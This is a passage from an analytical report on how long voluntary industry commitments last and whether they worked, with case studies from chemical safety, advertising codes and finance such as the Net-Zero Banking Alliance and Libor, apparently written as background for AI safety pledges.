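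Independent certification was supposed to fix the lack of outside checks, but researchers have found little sign that it improved results. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and compared members with other plants before and after certification became mandatory in 2005. On average, certification had no statistically discernible effect on emissions, although the study's 2013 draft had reported a decline.

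In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018) made a similar comparison at 1,136 facilities and found that certification had no significant effect on accidents. Their 2014 working paper also examined membership itself between 1995 and 2010, and found that it no longer brought a significant reduction in accidents. Either the early benefit faded or the rest of the industry caught up. These results are disappointing for a major reform, but they don't prove that certification did nothing, because serious accidents are rare and a modest improvement could easily go undetected.

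### The industry's own figures

The trade association's statistics look far more impressive. The American Chemistry Council reports in *Responsible Care® Companies Deliver Third Consecutive Year of Record-Low Employee Safety Rate* (2026) that its member companies are "5x safer" than American manufacturing as a whole and three times safer than the chemical business overall. Their rate of recordable injuries and illnesses has fallen by more than 26 percent since 2017. The association's 2026 fact sheet also reports a 24 percent reduction in the most serious class of process safety events, such as major leaks.

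These figures can be accurate even if the programme has no effect. The "5x safer" figure compares the current injury rates of two very different groups. Manufacturing includes meatpacking plants and sawmills, where people get hurt in ways that are uncommon in a chemical plant's control room. Even within chemicals, members tend to be larger companies, which may have been safer before they joined.

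The 26 percent fall compares members with their own past, so it would include any improvement happening across the industry anyway. Total toxicity-weighted emissions from the American chemical industry fell by nearly half during the years King and Lenox studied. The association could have presented a fall of that size as a success for Responsible Care, even though its members were improving no faster than other firms.

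The academic studies compare members' improvement with that of similar companies that stayed out. That is the right comparison for judging the programme, but the studies stop in 2010, and the association's current figures start in 2017. The studies also concentrate on toxic releases and accidents, while the association's headline numbers are about employee injuries. The association's claims about pollution are more modest. Members' hazardous air pollutants have fallen by 6 percent since 2017, according to the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care® Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025).

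### Lighter inspection

Membership may also have brought companies less scrutiny from regulators. In *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, Li and Khanna (2018) focused on OSHA's planned inspections of chemical facilities, the only kind not triggered by a facility's performance at the time. Members had fewer of these than non-members, and the inspections may have been more lenient, but the difference was too small to reduce a member's overall chance of being inspected. The later accident studies give little reason to reward joining with less scrutiny, though it would be reasonable if members were already safer.

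The industry also uses the programme in political arguments. In *ACC Members Are Safer and Cleaner Than Ever Before* (2024), an American Chemistry Council vice president praised it for "eliminating the need for unnecessary and duplicative regulatory burden". Moffet and colleagues report that Canadian environmental and labour groups complained about the industry citing Responsible Care while lobbying against stronger environmental powers. Yet membership didn't guarantee that a company obeyed existing law. In 1995 a Canadian member, Tioxide, received the largest penalty courts had ever imposed under federal environmental legislation.

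### Four programmes with end dates

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has also run voluntary chemical programmes with fixed goals or deadlines. Companies chose whether to join, but the agency designed or negotiated the terms, so these commitments differ from an industry's own code.

The EPA launched the 33/50 programme in 1991, asking companies to cut their releases and transfers of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33 percent by 1992 and 50 percent by 1995. The agency reported that industry reached the second target a year early. The commitment was met, but cuts made between 1988 and the programme's launch counted towards it. Researchers still disagree about how much of the remaining reduction the programme caused. Innes and Sam (2008) describe one study that found significant reductions and another, by Vidovic and Khanna, in which the effect disappeared after adjusting for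 changes over time.

When the High Production Volume Challenge began in 1998, companies made or imported about 2,800 chemicals in quantities of at least a million pounds a year, and the public had no basic hazard data for many of them. The EPA, the chemical industry and the campaign group Environmental Defense agreed that manufacturers would volunteer to supply the data by 2005. Companies took responsibility for more than 2,000 of the chemicals, but many data sets were missing or incomplete at the deadline. No company volunteered for some of the others, and from 2006 the EPA issued rules that compelled testing of a small number of them.

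PFOA is a long-lasting fluorinated chemical that manufacturers used in making non-stick coatings. In 2006, through the PFOA Stewardship Program, the EPA asked the eight main companies to cut their PFOA emissions and the PFOA content of their products by 95 percent from 2000 levels by 2010, and to work towards eliminating both by 2015. All eight reported that they had met the goals. The promise was unusually easy to follow up because it covered so few companies and a single family of chemicals. However, it solved less of the problem than the 95 percent figure suggests, because some producers switched to related fluorinated chemicals, such as GenX, which have raised health concerns of their own.

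The Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program did much worse. In January 2008 the EPA invited companies to submit what they knew about the tiny engineered particles they made, and to volunteer for further testing. About 30 companies and associations sent information, but only four agreed to the testing. In a 2009 interim review, the agency estimated that companies had not reported about 90 percent of the nanoscale materials likely to be on the market. The programme closed that December, and the EPA made a one-time report on such materials compulsory in 2017.

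It makes more sense to treat the nanoscale programme as a commitment that lapsed than as one that reached its end date. It ran for about its intended two years, but most of the information never arrived. Like the 2020 climate targets, all four programmes had planned end dates, so their lengths are little evidence of how long an open-ended promise lasts.

| Commitment | Start | First material weakening | End | Outcome | Source |
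|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care | 1985 (Canada), 1988 (US) | None clearly identified | None | Still running; law took over many of the original US duties by 2002 | Chemistry Industry Association of Canada; American Chemistry Council; Vidovic and colleagues |
| 33/50 | 1991 | None identified | 1995 | Fulfilled | Li and colleagues; Vidovic and colleagues; EPA |
| High Production Volume Challenge | 1998 | 2005, when many data sets were late or incomplete | Tailed off after 2005 | Partly fulfilled; binding test rules for a few remaining chemicals | EPA |
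| PFOA Stewardship Program | 2006 | None identified | 2015 | Fulfilled | EPA |
| Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program | 2008 | None before it closed | 2009 | Lapsed without meeting its aim; compulsory reporting from 2017 | EPA |

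## Advertising: broadcast bans and industry codes

Responsible Care has lasted partly because the chemical industry kept revising it. American distillers made a much simpler promise and left it unchanged for decades. They kept advertisements for spirits off the radio from 1936 and off television from 1948, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Prohibiting Television Advertising of Alcoholic Beverages*. One company, Seagram, broke the promise in March 1996, and the distillers' trade association had dropped it by November.

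### Why the distillers' ban held

The distillers' ban began as a concession to people who were angry that Prohibition had ended in 1933. Hemphill (1998), in *Regulation*, points out that brewers and winemakers faced less hostility and saw no need to make a similar promise. Explanations of why the distillers kept to the ban for so long are partly guesswork. The Christian Science Monitor's *Furor Brewing Over Seagram Plan for More TV Liquor Ads* found no documented history of why they had adopted the television ban in the first place.

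Pressure from Congress probably helped. Congress held six sets of hearings on alcohol advertising between 1948 and 1954, according to the Congressional Research Service (1985), and in the 1950s it considered bills to ban liquor advertising from the air and from interstate commerce. None passed, according to the teaching website History Matters, but a distiller who advertised on television in those years would have given the bills' supporters a good argument.

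A distiller who wanted to advertise would also have had trouble finding a large station to run its commercials. In 1961 an agency offered broadcasters commercials for Old Hickory bourbon. Broadcasting Telecasting (1961) reported that the larger stations liked them but said that running them might not be in their interest. The agency presumed that these stations subscribed to the broadcasters' own code, which also ruled out advertising for spirits.

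Each distiller lost fairly little by keeping the ban as long as the others kept it too, because none was losing customers to another distiller's commercials and all of them saved the price of airtime.

### How Seagram broke it

By the 1990s the distillers' bigger problem was competition from beer. American spirits sales had fallen from about 200 million nine-litre cases in 1979 to 135 million in 1996. Between 1970 and 1995 spirits' share of the alcohol market fell from 44 to 29 percent, while beer's rose from 45 to 59 percent. Brewers spent $626 million on television advertising in 1995. Industry analysts blamed the decline in spirits on healthier lifestyles, drink-driving laws and a general move away from strong drinks, so the ban may not have been the main cause. But Seagram's executives had seen evidence that television advertising increased sales of products as different as cameras and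 nicotine patches, and they wanted to use television too.

Hemphill describes a 27-page memorandum from the autumn of 1995 on how Seagram could air liquor commercials. The main risk was that stations would refuse them for fear that regulators would retaliate against all alcohol advertising, including the beer commercials that stations depended on. Seagram therefore decided to start on cable and local stations without announcing it.

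Seagram first showed a commercial for Crown Royal whisky in March 1996, during an equestrian event on a cable channel. In June it ran the same commercial on a station in Corpus Christi, Texas, and said that the ban penalised spirits because beer and wine faced no restrictions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OTHER NEWS* (1996). The reaction in Texas was mild. The Los Angeles Times' *Seagram Plans More TV Ads for Whiskey* reported that the company received about 100 calls, with mixed opinions. Seagram then expanded to more stations.

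In October Seagram began advertising a gin on the radio. The distiller of Baileys had its advertising agency approach local television stations, and a third company, Sidney Frank Importing, soon followed. On 7 November the trade association's eight-member policy board, which represented about 90 percent of the spirits sold in the United States, voted unanimously to end the ban.

Only three companies are known to have broken the ban before the vote, so most distillers were still following it when it ended. The others could now expect to lose business to Seagram as well as to the brewers if they stayed off the air. The legal threat had also shrunk. In May 1996 the Supreme Court had struck down Rhode Island's ban on advertising liquor prices, and Hemphill thought that a law against all broadcast advertising of spirits would probably fail in court as well.

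### Threats, but no law

Politicians reacted quickly. President Clinton told the industry to "get back on the ban", and Representative Joseph Kennedy II promised to reintroduce legislation restricting broadcast alcohol advertising. Alaska, ten other states and Puerto Rico petitioned the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters, to prohibit the commercials. But in July 1997 the FCC, with one of its five seats vacant, split two to two on whether even to open an inquiry. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, did investigate, although its head of consumer protection had already doubted that the agency could justify treating spirits differently from beer.

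Congress never wrote the ban into federal law, so it counts as abandoned, after 60 years on radio and 48 on television.

The threats had more effect on broadcasters, who worried about losing beer advertising, as the Los Angeles Times (1996) reported. ABC, CBS and Fox immediately said they would refuse spirits commercials. NBC left the decision to its stations but advised against accepting them. Seagram bypassed the networks, and by April 1998 its commercials had run in 51 television markets and 119 radio markets, according to the Los Angeles Times (1998).

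In December 2001 NBC became the first network to agree to run liquor ads, in a deal with the British company Diageo. It reversed the decision three months later, after the commerce committees of both houses of Congress asked it to reconsider or explain the decision at hearings, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (*NBC ditches plan to run liquor commercials*). Some of the ban's effect outlasted the distillers' promise by more than five years because networks were still refusing the ads.

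The distillers replaced the ban with 26 guidelines meant to keep their advertising away from young people. A later standard for the alcohol industry required at least 70 percent of an advertisement's audience to be 21 or older. The FTC found that 93.1 percent of placements met it, according to Next TV's *FTC Report Gives Props To Alcohol Marketing Self Regulation*. Compliance was good, but the standard was undemanding, because roughly 70 percent of Americans are that old and a programme whose audience matched the general population would just about qualify.

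### The Television Code

The National Association of Broadcasters, the trade association for American radio and television, introduced its Television Code on 1 March 1952. The Code covered programmes as well as advertising. Any station could subscribe. In 1978 more than 65 percent of commercial stations did, and they accounted for about 85 percent of viewing.

Stations affiliated with a network could show up to 9.5 minutes of commercials per hour in prime time and up to 16 minutes at other times. They could generally interrupt prime-time programmes only four times an hour, with no more than four commercials in a row. No commercial shorter than 60 seconds could promote two unrelated products. Independent stations and children's programmes had separate limits.

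The association monitored stations and could suspend one after a formal hearing. A suspended station lost the right to display the association's "Seal of Good Practice". An official of the Code said that the power to threaten stations with expulsion also had "its own inhibiting value", because no station wanted a reputation for defying the system. National advertisers also had to follow the Code to get onto the networks.

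On 14 June 1979 the Justice Department sued the association under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, arguing that competitors had agreed to limit the supply of something they all sold. A limit of nine and a half minutes an hour leaves room for at most 19 half-minute commercials. If advertisers want 25, stations can raise the price until demand falls to 19. Viewers see fewer commercials, but advertisers pay more for each one and may pass the cost on to customers.

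In March 1982, in *United States v. National Association of Broadcasters*, Judge Greene struck down the rule against advertising two products in a commercial shorter than 60 seconds (Greene 1982). A company that needed only 30 seconds had to buy 60, which could cost over $100,000 extra on a popular programme. He thought this was especially hard on small firms, which might have one successful product and want to use a few seconds to introduce another. He left the limits on commercial minutes and interruptions for a trial, because it was unclear whether they had raised prices. Airtime was limited anyway, and stations' licences already discouraged them from filling too much of it with commercials.

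The association had argued that the Code was voluntary. Greene replied that price-fixing agreements are almost always voluntary in that sense, since no court would enforce them. He also found that subscribers were contractually obliged to follow the Code, and that its enforcement was more organised than that of most illegal agreements between competitors. Monitoring and penalties make an industry code more credible, but they also make it look more like a cartel.

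The association's other main argument was that the Code protected viewers from too much advertising. Greene held that this was no defence even if true, because Congress had decided that competition was in the public interest and only Congress could make exceptions. Antitrust claims against AI companies over a slowdown raise a similar problem.

The association settled before trial in July 1982, agreeing to drop all three sets of rules and never adopt similar ones, according to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (1982). The settlement didn't affect the rest of the Code, and each station could still set its own limits, but the association abandoned the entire Code anyway. By January 1983, The Christian Science Monitor was calling for a new form of self-policing in case the enforcement office closed, in *Commercials unlimited* (1983).

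In *United States v. National Ass'n of Broadcasters* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 1982), a campaign group, Action for Children's Television, asked the court to save the industry's limits on advertising to children. The judge sympathised but said he had no power to do so, and suggested that the FCC could act instead. In 1974 the FCC had described the industry's limits for children's programmes as comparable to the rules it would otherwise have considered. The voluntary limits had therefore helped make regulation seem unnecessary, and the antitrust case then removed them. Congress did not limit advertising in children's programmes by law until 1990.

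No law took over the Code's main duties, so it counts as abandoned. That label is slightly misleading because the broadcasters were still enforcing the Code when the government sued them.

### The Cigarette Advertising Code

Cigarette makers agreed on an advertising code in April 1964, three months after the Surgeon General had reported that smoking causes lung cancer. The FTC was by then preparing to require health warnings. The companies promised not to aim advertisements at people under 21 or make unproven health claims. An outside administrator, the former New Jersey governor Robert Meyner, could fine a company up to $100,000 for breaking the rules. As written, the code was much stricter than the original American version of Responsible Care.

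Later assessments of the industry's self-regulation are unfavourable. *Key Principles of Promotion and Rationales for Regulation*, a chapter in an American monograph on tobacco and the media, lists the failure of self-regulation among the arguments for regulating tobacco promotion. This general verdict doesn't include a rate of compliance with the 1964 code. Such a rate would be hard to calculate because it would depend on deciding which advertisements were aimed at teenagers. A commercial in a popular family programme could reach millions of teenagers without showing any young people.

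In 1970 Congress banned cigarette advertising on radio and television, effective January 1971. The companies had offered in 1969 to stop advertising there if Congress protected them from antitrust law. Since 1967 the FCC had required stations that ran cigarette commercials to broadcast anti-smoking messages as well. A company that stopped advertising alone would have left the audience to its competitors, but a ban applied to all of them and also ended the stations' obligation to run the anti-smoking messages.

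In broadcasting, the law was stricter than the code because it also banned advertising to adults, but it did not restrict advertising in magazines or on billboards. The code therefore became law only for broadcasting, about six years after the companies announced it.

### The complaint body

The advertising industry has had more lasting success with a system for judging complaints about misleading advertisements. It set up the National Advertising Division and an appeal board on 18 May 1971, according to *50 Years of Advertising Industry Self-Regulation* by BBB National Programs, the non-profit that now runs both. As with cigarettes, the industry faced a growing threat of tighter regulation, which EBSCO's *U.S. Advertising Industry Organizes Self-Regulation* gives as the reason for the system.

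The National Advertising Division acts as a neutral judge between an advertiser and whoever challenges the advertisement. If the division finds against an advertiser, the company can appeal, change the advertisement or refuse. About 95 percent comply, according to Natural Products Insider's *How National Advertising Division has increased trust in dietary supplement advertising*. ACC Docket, a magazine for company lawyers, reports that companies refuse in under 10 percent of cases, which the division then refers to a government agency or to platforms such as Facebook. Both figures cover only disputes that the division has handled, so they don't show how honest advertising is in general.

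Several features probably help explain why the system has lasted 55 years. The companies that pay for it can use it to stop a competitor's misleading claims without going to court. Deceptive advertising is also illegal, so a company that ignores a ruling may have to answer to the FTC. And the division judges one advertisement at a time and never asks companies to give up television or buy less airtime, so it looks less like the cartel that the Justice Department saw in the Television Code.

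### Food advertising to children

In 2006 food companies and the same self-regulatory organisation created the Children's Food and Beverage Advertising Initiative. Members promise either to run no advertising directed mainly at children or to use it only for products that meet common nutrition standards. They also do not advertise in elementary and middle schools, according to BBB National Programs' *Children's Food & Beverage Advertising Initiative (CFBAI)*.

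Ten years after companies began carrying out the promise, the UConn Rudd Center's *FACTS 2017* (2017) found that many members had cut their advertising to children, especially on children's television. But children were seeing significantly more advertising from other companies, and food marketing was spreading on social media.

The best recent figures come from *Trends in Children's Exposure to Food and Beverage Advertising on Television* (Powell and colleagues, 2024), which used television ratings to estimate how many food, drink and restaurant advertisements children saw between 2013 and 2022. The number they saw during children's programmes fell by 96 percent, but children under 12 were still seeing more than 1,000 food-related advertisements a year, most of them for unhealthy products (UIC Today, *Kids now see fewer TV ads for unhealthy food and drinks*).

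Both results can be true because children also watch programmes made for everyone, which the promise doesn't cover. Suppose a child sees 100 food advertisements in a month, 40 of them during children's programmes. A 96 percent cut in those 40 leaves the child seeing about 62 advertisements a month. Children were also moving from television to streaming over the same years, so the initiative doesn't account for the whole decline.

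The industry prefers to cite the larger number. BBB National Programs' *CFBAI Overview Graphic* features the 96 percent fall, and the organization cites a 98 percent fall in children's exposure to its members' advertisements when arguing against a proposed legal ban. It says supporters of the ban, which is part of the Childhood Diabetes Reduction Act, rely on decade-old data. That complaint is reasonable, but it is a weaker argument against a ban, because a law could bind companies that never joined the initiative. However, a law limited to child-directed advertising would also miss most of the advertising children see during general programmes.

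The two sides also disagree about the internet. The same graphic cites a study of mobile devices in which the median child aged 2 to 11 saw no food advertisements, which means at least half saw none, but the rest could have seen many. Other researchers found in 2025 that two-thirds of children saw food brands on YouTube, where a brand can appear in a video even if no one bought an advertisement. In February 2026, almost 20 years after the initiative began, its members agreed to apply stricter nutrition standards across digital platforms, including to posts by paid influencers, according to FoodNavigator's *Food companies further limit advertising to children across digital media* (2026).

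| Commitment | Start | First material weakening | End | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spirits advertising ban | 1936 (radio), 1948 (television) | March 1996, when Seagram broke it | November 1996 | Abandoned | Hemphill; Congressional Research Service |
| Television Code | 1952 | March 1982, when a court struck down one rule | 1983 | Abandoned after an antitrust case; limits for children's programmes became law in 1990 | Greene; Justice Department |
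| Cigarette Advertising Code | 1964 | None clearly identified | 1970, when Congress passed the broadcast ban | Converted into law for radio and television only | Congressional Research Service |
| Advertising complaint body | 1971 | None identified | None | Still running | BBB National Programs; ACC Docket |
| Children's Food and Beverage Advertising Initiative | 2006 | None identified | None | Still running; stricter digital rules agreed in 2026 | Powell and colleagues; FoodNavigator |

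## Finance: bank alliances, supervision by consent and market codes

Antitrust law ended the broadcasters' Television Code and later threatened a commitment by banks, the Net-Zero Banking Alliance. Forty-three banks from 23 countries launched the alliance on 21 April 2021. They had combined assets of $28.5 trillion, according to the UN climate secretariat's *New Financial Alliance for Net Zero Emissions Launches* (UNFCCC, 2021). The alliance more than tripled its membership, then lost twelve large American and Canadian banks in two months, made its duties optional, and closed just under four and a half years after its launch.

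The banks made a climate commitment to reduce the emissions of the companies they finance. A safety promise usually concerns a company's own products or plants, which limits what we can learn about safety promises from the collapse of the banks' commitment.

### What the banks promised

Members signed UNEP FI's *NZBA Commitment Statement* (2021), promising to align the emissions from their lending and investment with net zero by 2050, on a path consistent with limiting warming to 1.5°C. UNEP FI, the UN Environment Programme's finance initiative, convened the alliance. A bank could keep the promise by lending less to polluters or by getting them to pollute less.

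Members had 18 months from joining to set their first targets for 2030 and 2050. Within 36 months they had to set targets for all or most of nine carbon-intensive sectors, such as coal, cement and transport, and they had to report progress every year. But UNEP FI's *Guidelines for Climate Target Setting for Banks* (2021) defined "shall" as mandatory only on a "comply-or-explain" basis, so a bank could skip a requirement if it gave a reason.

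The first rules also left out banks' work helping companies issue shares and bonds. UNEP FI's *NZBA member banks vote in favour of adopting updated guidelines* (2024) acknowledges that this was the largest source of emissions for some banks. Members voted in March 2024 to include it. The change needed two-thirds of the votes cast, with more than half of the members voting, and it cleared both thresholds comfortably, according to Sustainable Investor's *NZBA Sets More Ambitious Climate Targets*. The new targets were due to take effect on 1 November 2025, but the alliance closed four weeks earlier.

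### Pressure from both sides

The alliance had 119 members by late 2022. By late 2024 UNEP FI listed 145, which held 41 percent of the world's banking assets.

Some of the largest members were uneasy well before they left. In September 2022 American banks threatened to quit over the legal risks of stricter fossil fuel criteria from Race to Zero, the UN campaign that had accredited the alliance's pledge. The alliance's chair, Tracey McDermott, assured members in a letter published by UNEP FI that the campaign could not impose requirements on them. That October the alliance's umbrella group stopped requiring members to join the campaign, as Binnie and Kerber (2022) reported in *Mark Carney-led grouping drops U.N. climate initiative requirement*.

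Others thought the alliance asked too little. According to Rives (2024), the German bank GLS left in early 2023 over a report that 72 percent of members were still financing fossil fuel projects in Africa. Britain's OakNorth left in February 2023 because it didn't have enough staff for all its climate memberships.

The most effective pressure came from Republican officials in the United States. A 2021 Texas law prohibited state and local governments from signing contracts worth $100,000 or more with companies that boycott the fossil fuel industry, according to The Bond Buyer's *JP Morgan joins exodus from climate group*. In October 2023 the state's attorney general, Ken Paxton, began reviewing whether banks in the alliance were boycotters. His office approves most public bond offerings in Texas (BNN Bloomberg, *Wall Street Banks Cleared by Texas After Exiting Climate Group*, 2025), so he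 could threaten a profitable line of business. In January 2024 he barred Barclays, which he said had declined to answer questions.

Republicans also alleged that the alliance broke antitrust law, because competitors had jointly pledged to steer their financing towards net zero. Several states and the House of Representatives investigated, according to the trade publication ESG Dive (2025). Unlike in the broadcasters' case, no court had ruled on whether the rules were illegal when the alliance closed.

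The six big American banks all stayed in the alliance for 14 months after Paxton opened his reviews, then left within nine weeks of Donald Trump's election victory in November 2024.

| Date | Departures |
|---|---|
| 6 December 2024 | Goldman Sachs |
| 20 December 2024 | Wells Fargo |
| Late December 2024 | Citigroup and Bank of America |
| 2 January 2025 | Morgan Stanley |
| 7 January 2025 | JPMorgan Chase |
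| By 31 January 2025 | Canada's six largest banks |
| 15 April 2025 | Triodos |
| July and August 2025 | HSBC, Barclays and UBS |

The timing suggests that the banks could tolerate a hostile state official but not the prospect of a hostile federal government as well. Each exit also made the remaining American members easier to single out. Paxton closed his reviews of Wells Fargo, Bank of America, Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan after they left, and took credit for the departures in the Texas Attorney General's *Following Attorney General Ken Paxton's Urging, All US-Based Major Banks Withdraw*. Wells Fargo gave no reason for leaving.

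### Making the duties optional

In April 2025 the remaining members of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance voted to turn their duties into recommendations. The alliance's chair at the time put support at 90 percent, but individual votes stayed secret, according to Global Trade Review's *Net Zero Banking Alliance backpedals on climate goals*. The alliance's new *Guidance for Climate Target Setting for Banks* (2025) opens with a disclaimer that it creates no binding obligations.

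The loss of the word "shall" in April 2025 was the first material weakening, almost exactly four years after the launch. It mattered more than the change in the temperature goal from 1.5°C to "well below 2°C, striving for 1.5°C", which got more news coverage. That change was smaller than it looked because, although the pledge members signed in 2021 specified 1.5°C, the guidelines published alongside it called only for alignment with the Paris Agreement, whose wording is almost identical to the 2025 version.

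The chair hoped the looser rules would attract more banks. But Triodos, a Dutch bank specialising in sustainable lending, left the same day because it thought the new rules were too weak, and HSBC, Barclays and UBS left within four months. On 27 August the steering group paused the alliance's work and asked members to vote on ending membership altogether, as UNEP FI (2025) announced. The members agreed, and the alliance shut down on 3 October, according to Bloomberg's *Bank Climate Group Formally Winds Down After Wall Street Exodus* (2025).

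ESG Dive noted that the guidance is still online, in a fourth version that no longer mentions the alliance. Any bank can follow it, but none has to report whether it does. The alliance therefore counts as abandoned.

### What its collapse can tell us

Most of the American banks that left kept their own net-zero targets at first. Wells Fargo was the exception, dropping its 2050 target for financed emissions in March 2025. The individual promises have outlasted the joint one, though some are weakening. By September 2026, the TPI Centre, the London School of Economics' climate transition centre, was describing banks more generally as rolling back some commitments (*Upcoming webinar*, 2026).

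It isn't clear that the joint promise changed much while it lasted. *Business as Usual* (Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez, 2024) used confidential euro-area loan records to test whether banks that joined the alliance cut lending to the sectors they had targeted by more than they cut other lending, and by more than banks that had not joined. It found no such cut, and its estimates rule out one larger than 2.6 percent. Borrowers were no more likely to set their own climate targets after their bank joined, and those covered by the EU's carbon market did not significantly reduce their emissions. Banks that joined gained better environmental ratings.

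When the alliance started, no bank had set a 2030 target for a particular sector using a 1.5°C scenario, and by late 2024 more than half of its members had. Most of the pledges were less than three years old when Sastry and colleagues published, so lending might have changed later. But on the evidence available, the alliance was much better at getting banks to set targets than at getting them to lend differently.

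The alliance is useful evidence for safety promises because its members were competitors who jointly promised to restrict their business, and a government turned against the promise. The members who left first were among the largest, and looser rules didn't keep the others in. Because the promise was joint, opponents also had a legal argument that they would not have had against one bank acting alone.

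Its lifetime is much weaker evidence of how long a safety promise lasts. An accident at one chemical company hurts other chemical companies, but a bank loses little when another bank's client burns coal. An organised political campaign also targeted fossil fuel finance, and most safety measures have no such opponents.

### Supervision by consent

The Consolidated Supervised Entities programme also lasted about four years, but it had the opposite problem, because the banks had good reasons to stay and the supervision was weak. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates brokers, created it in 2004 to supervise entire investment banking groups. Five of them had no other group-level supervisor: Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley.

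A bank that joined agreed to let the SEC examine the parent company's books, to report regularly on its finances and to keep a documented system for controlling risk. It also had to hold enough cash and other resources to last a year without unsecured borrowing. It had to keep capital of at least 10 percent of its risk-weighted assets or warn the SEC.

The programme was voluntary, but refusing to join would have been expensive. In return for joining, an investment bank's brokerage arm could calculate its required capital with mathematical models, which was more favourable to it than the standard rule. Joining also spared the bank restrictions that the EU was about to place on American investment banks with no group-wide supervisor at home.

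Bear Stearns ran out of funding in March 2008 and sold itself to JPMorgan with help from the Federal Reserve. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008) found that the bank had collapsed despite complying with the programme's capital and liquidity requirements.

Both requirements had gaps. The liquidity test assumed that a bank in trouble would lose its unsecured loans, but lenders also refused Bear Stearns loans backed by good collateral. The capital test depended on the risk weights. If a bank holds $100 billion of assets with a risk weight of 20 percent, they count as $20 billion, and $2 billion of capital is enough to pass even though the bank has borrowed the other $98 billion. The programme had no separate limit on borrowing. (The standard rule it replaced had one, but it let brokers choose a different test instead.)

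The inspector general was harsher about the SEC's own staff. The staff knew that Bear Stearns's mortgage holdings exceeded its internal limits, that it had borrowed heavily, and that its mortgage risk managers were short of people and expertise. They did not make it reduce its holdings or its borrowing. The SEC had also approved four of the five banks before it finished inspecting them. The inspector general explicitly did not claim that any of this caused Bear Stearns's collapse.

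The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, ended the programme the day after the audit's date. "Voluntary regulation does not work," he said in an SEC statement, arguing that the banks' freedom to withdraw had weakened the programme from the start. SEC Actions' *The Collapse of Bear Stearns And The SEC's Requests For Additional Authority* points out that the programme had no firms left to supervise by then. Lehman had gone bankrupt, Merrill Lynch had agreed to a sale to Bank of America, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were becoming bank holding companies under the Federal Reserve.

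Cox's explanation, which blames the voluntary design, is only partly convincing. A supervisor has less power over banks that can leave, but the audit mostly describes staff who saw the risks and didn't press the banks about them. Compulsory supervision with the same tests and staff might well have missed the same problems. Cox also had an interest in blaming the design, because he headed the agency that had run the program.

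I count the programme as abandoned because the SEC closed it without a new law to replace it. Someone could reasonably call it a conversion instead, since the two surviving banks moved to compulsory supervision under existing law.

### A code that became law while it worked

The City of London's takeover code lasted far longer. The Bank of England and the City's main financial institutions set up the Takeover Panel in 1968, after several takeover battles in which bidders and directors had treated small shareholders badly. The code requires a bidder to treat all holders of the same class of shares equally and stops directors from blocking a bid without shareholders' approval. Since the 1970s, anyone who acquires 30 percent of a company's voting rights has normally had to make an offer for the remaining shares.

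The panel had no legal powers for its first 38 years. It could criticise offenders publicly, or ask banks, brokers and lawyers to stop acting for them, which the City calls cold-shouldering. This was a serious threat because nobody can run a large takeover without advisers, and the advisers needed to stay on good terms with the panel for their next deal. In December 1986, in a case brought by the company Datafin, the Court of Appeal held that judges could review the panel's decisions because it performed a public function, even though no statute had created it.

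Britain gave the panel legal powers in May 2006, when an EU directive required every member state to have a takeover authority with such powers. The Companies Act 2006 then made the arrangement permanent. The panel still wrote and enforced the code, but it could now ask a court to enforce its rulings. It first did so in 2017, against a businessman who had refused to make a compulsory offer for shares in the owner of Rangers football club.

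The takeover code is a good precedent for proposals to model an AI standards body on financial self-regulation, but its main sanction depended on a small market in which offenders needed the other members' help.

### A code that became law after a scandal

Libor, the London interbank offered rate, was supposed to measure what banks paid to borrow from each other. The British Bankers' Association began publishing it in 1986. Every working day a panel of banks estimated their own borrowing costs, and the rate was the average of the middle half of those estimates. By 2012 contracts worth at least $300 trillion depended on Libor, which no regulator directly supervised.

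Discarding extreme estimates gave limited protection against manipulation, because a discarded estimate could still change the average. Suppose eight banks submit estimates from 3.01 to 3.08 percent, in steps of 0.01. The middle four average 3.045 percent. If the bank at 3.03 submits 3.10 instead, its estimate is discarded, but 3.07 joins the middle four and the average rises to 3.055 percent. That increase of 0.01 percentage points is worth $250,000 over three months on a $10 billion contract, so a trader could profit by asking a colleague to submit a favorable estimate.

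In June 2012 Barclays agreed to pay about £290 million to British and American authorities over false interest-rate submissions that went back to 2005. Some favoured its traders, who had asked for them, and others made the bank look healthier than it was during the financial crisis. Journalists had publicly questioned the submissions in 2008, but the bankers' association reviewed its system that year and left it mostly unchanged.

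The Wheatley Review, which the British government commissioned after the Barclays case, recommended regulation and a new administrator. From April 2013, the Financial Services Act 2012 made submitting rates and running Libor regulated activities, and made manipulating it a specific crime. A new company took over from the association in 2014. But by then banks were making so few of the loans Libor was meant to measure that regulators decided to phase it out. The last rates appeared in September 2024.

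The association's scheme had lasted 27 years when the law took over, but at least one bank had been breaking its central promise for the last third of that time. The false submissions became public only in 2012, so the first material weakening is dated to that year. Counting secret failures would move the date to 2005 or earlier. A pledge that relies on honest self-reporting can appear to work for years after it has stopped working.

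Both codes lasted much longer before becoming law than the eight-year median of the RSPB's ten cases. All ten began in 1994 or later and had been replaced by law by 2014, so none could have lasted 27 years.

### The Equator Principles

In June 2003, ten banks adopted the Equator Principles, which apply to loans for large projects such as dams, mines and pipelines. A member bank sorts each project by its likely environmental and social harm, requires an assessment of the risky ones, and writes the resulting safeguards into the loan agreement. If the borrower won't comply, the bank is supposed to refuse the loan. The principles first covered projects costing $50 million or more, and a revision in 2006 lowered the minimum to $10 million.

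In early 2024 Citigroup, Bank of America, JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo left the association that runs the principles. About 130 institutions remained, so the departures did far less damage than the same banks' exit from the Net-Zero Banking Alliance a few months later.

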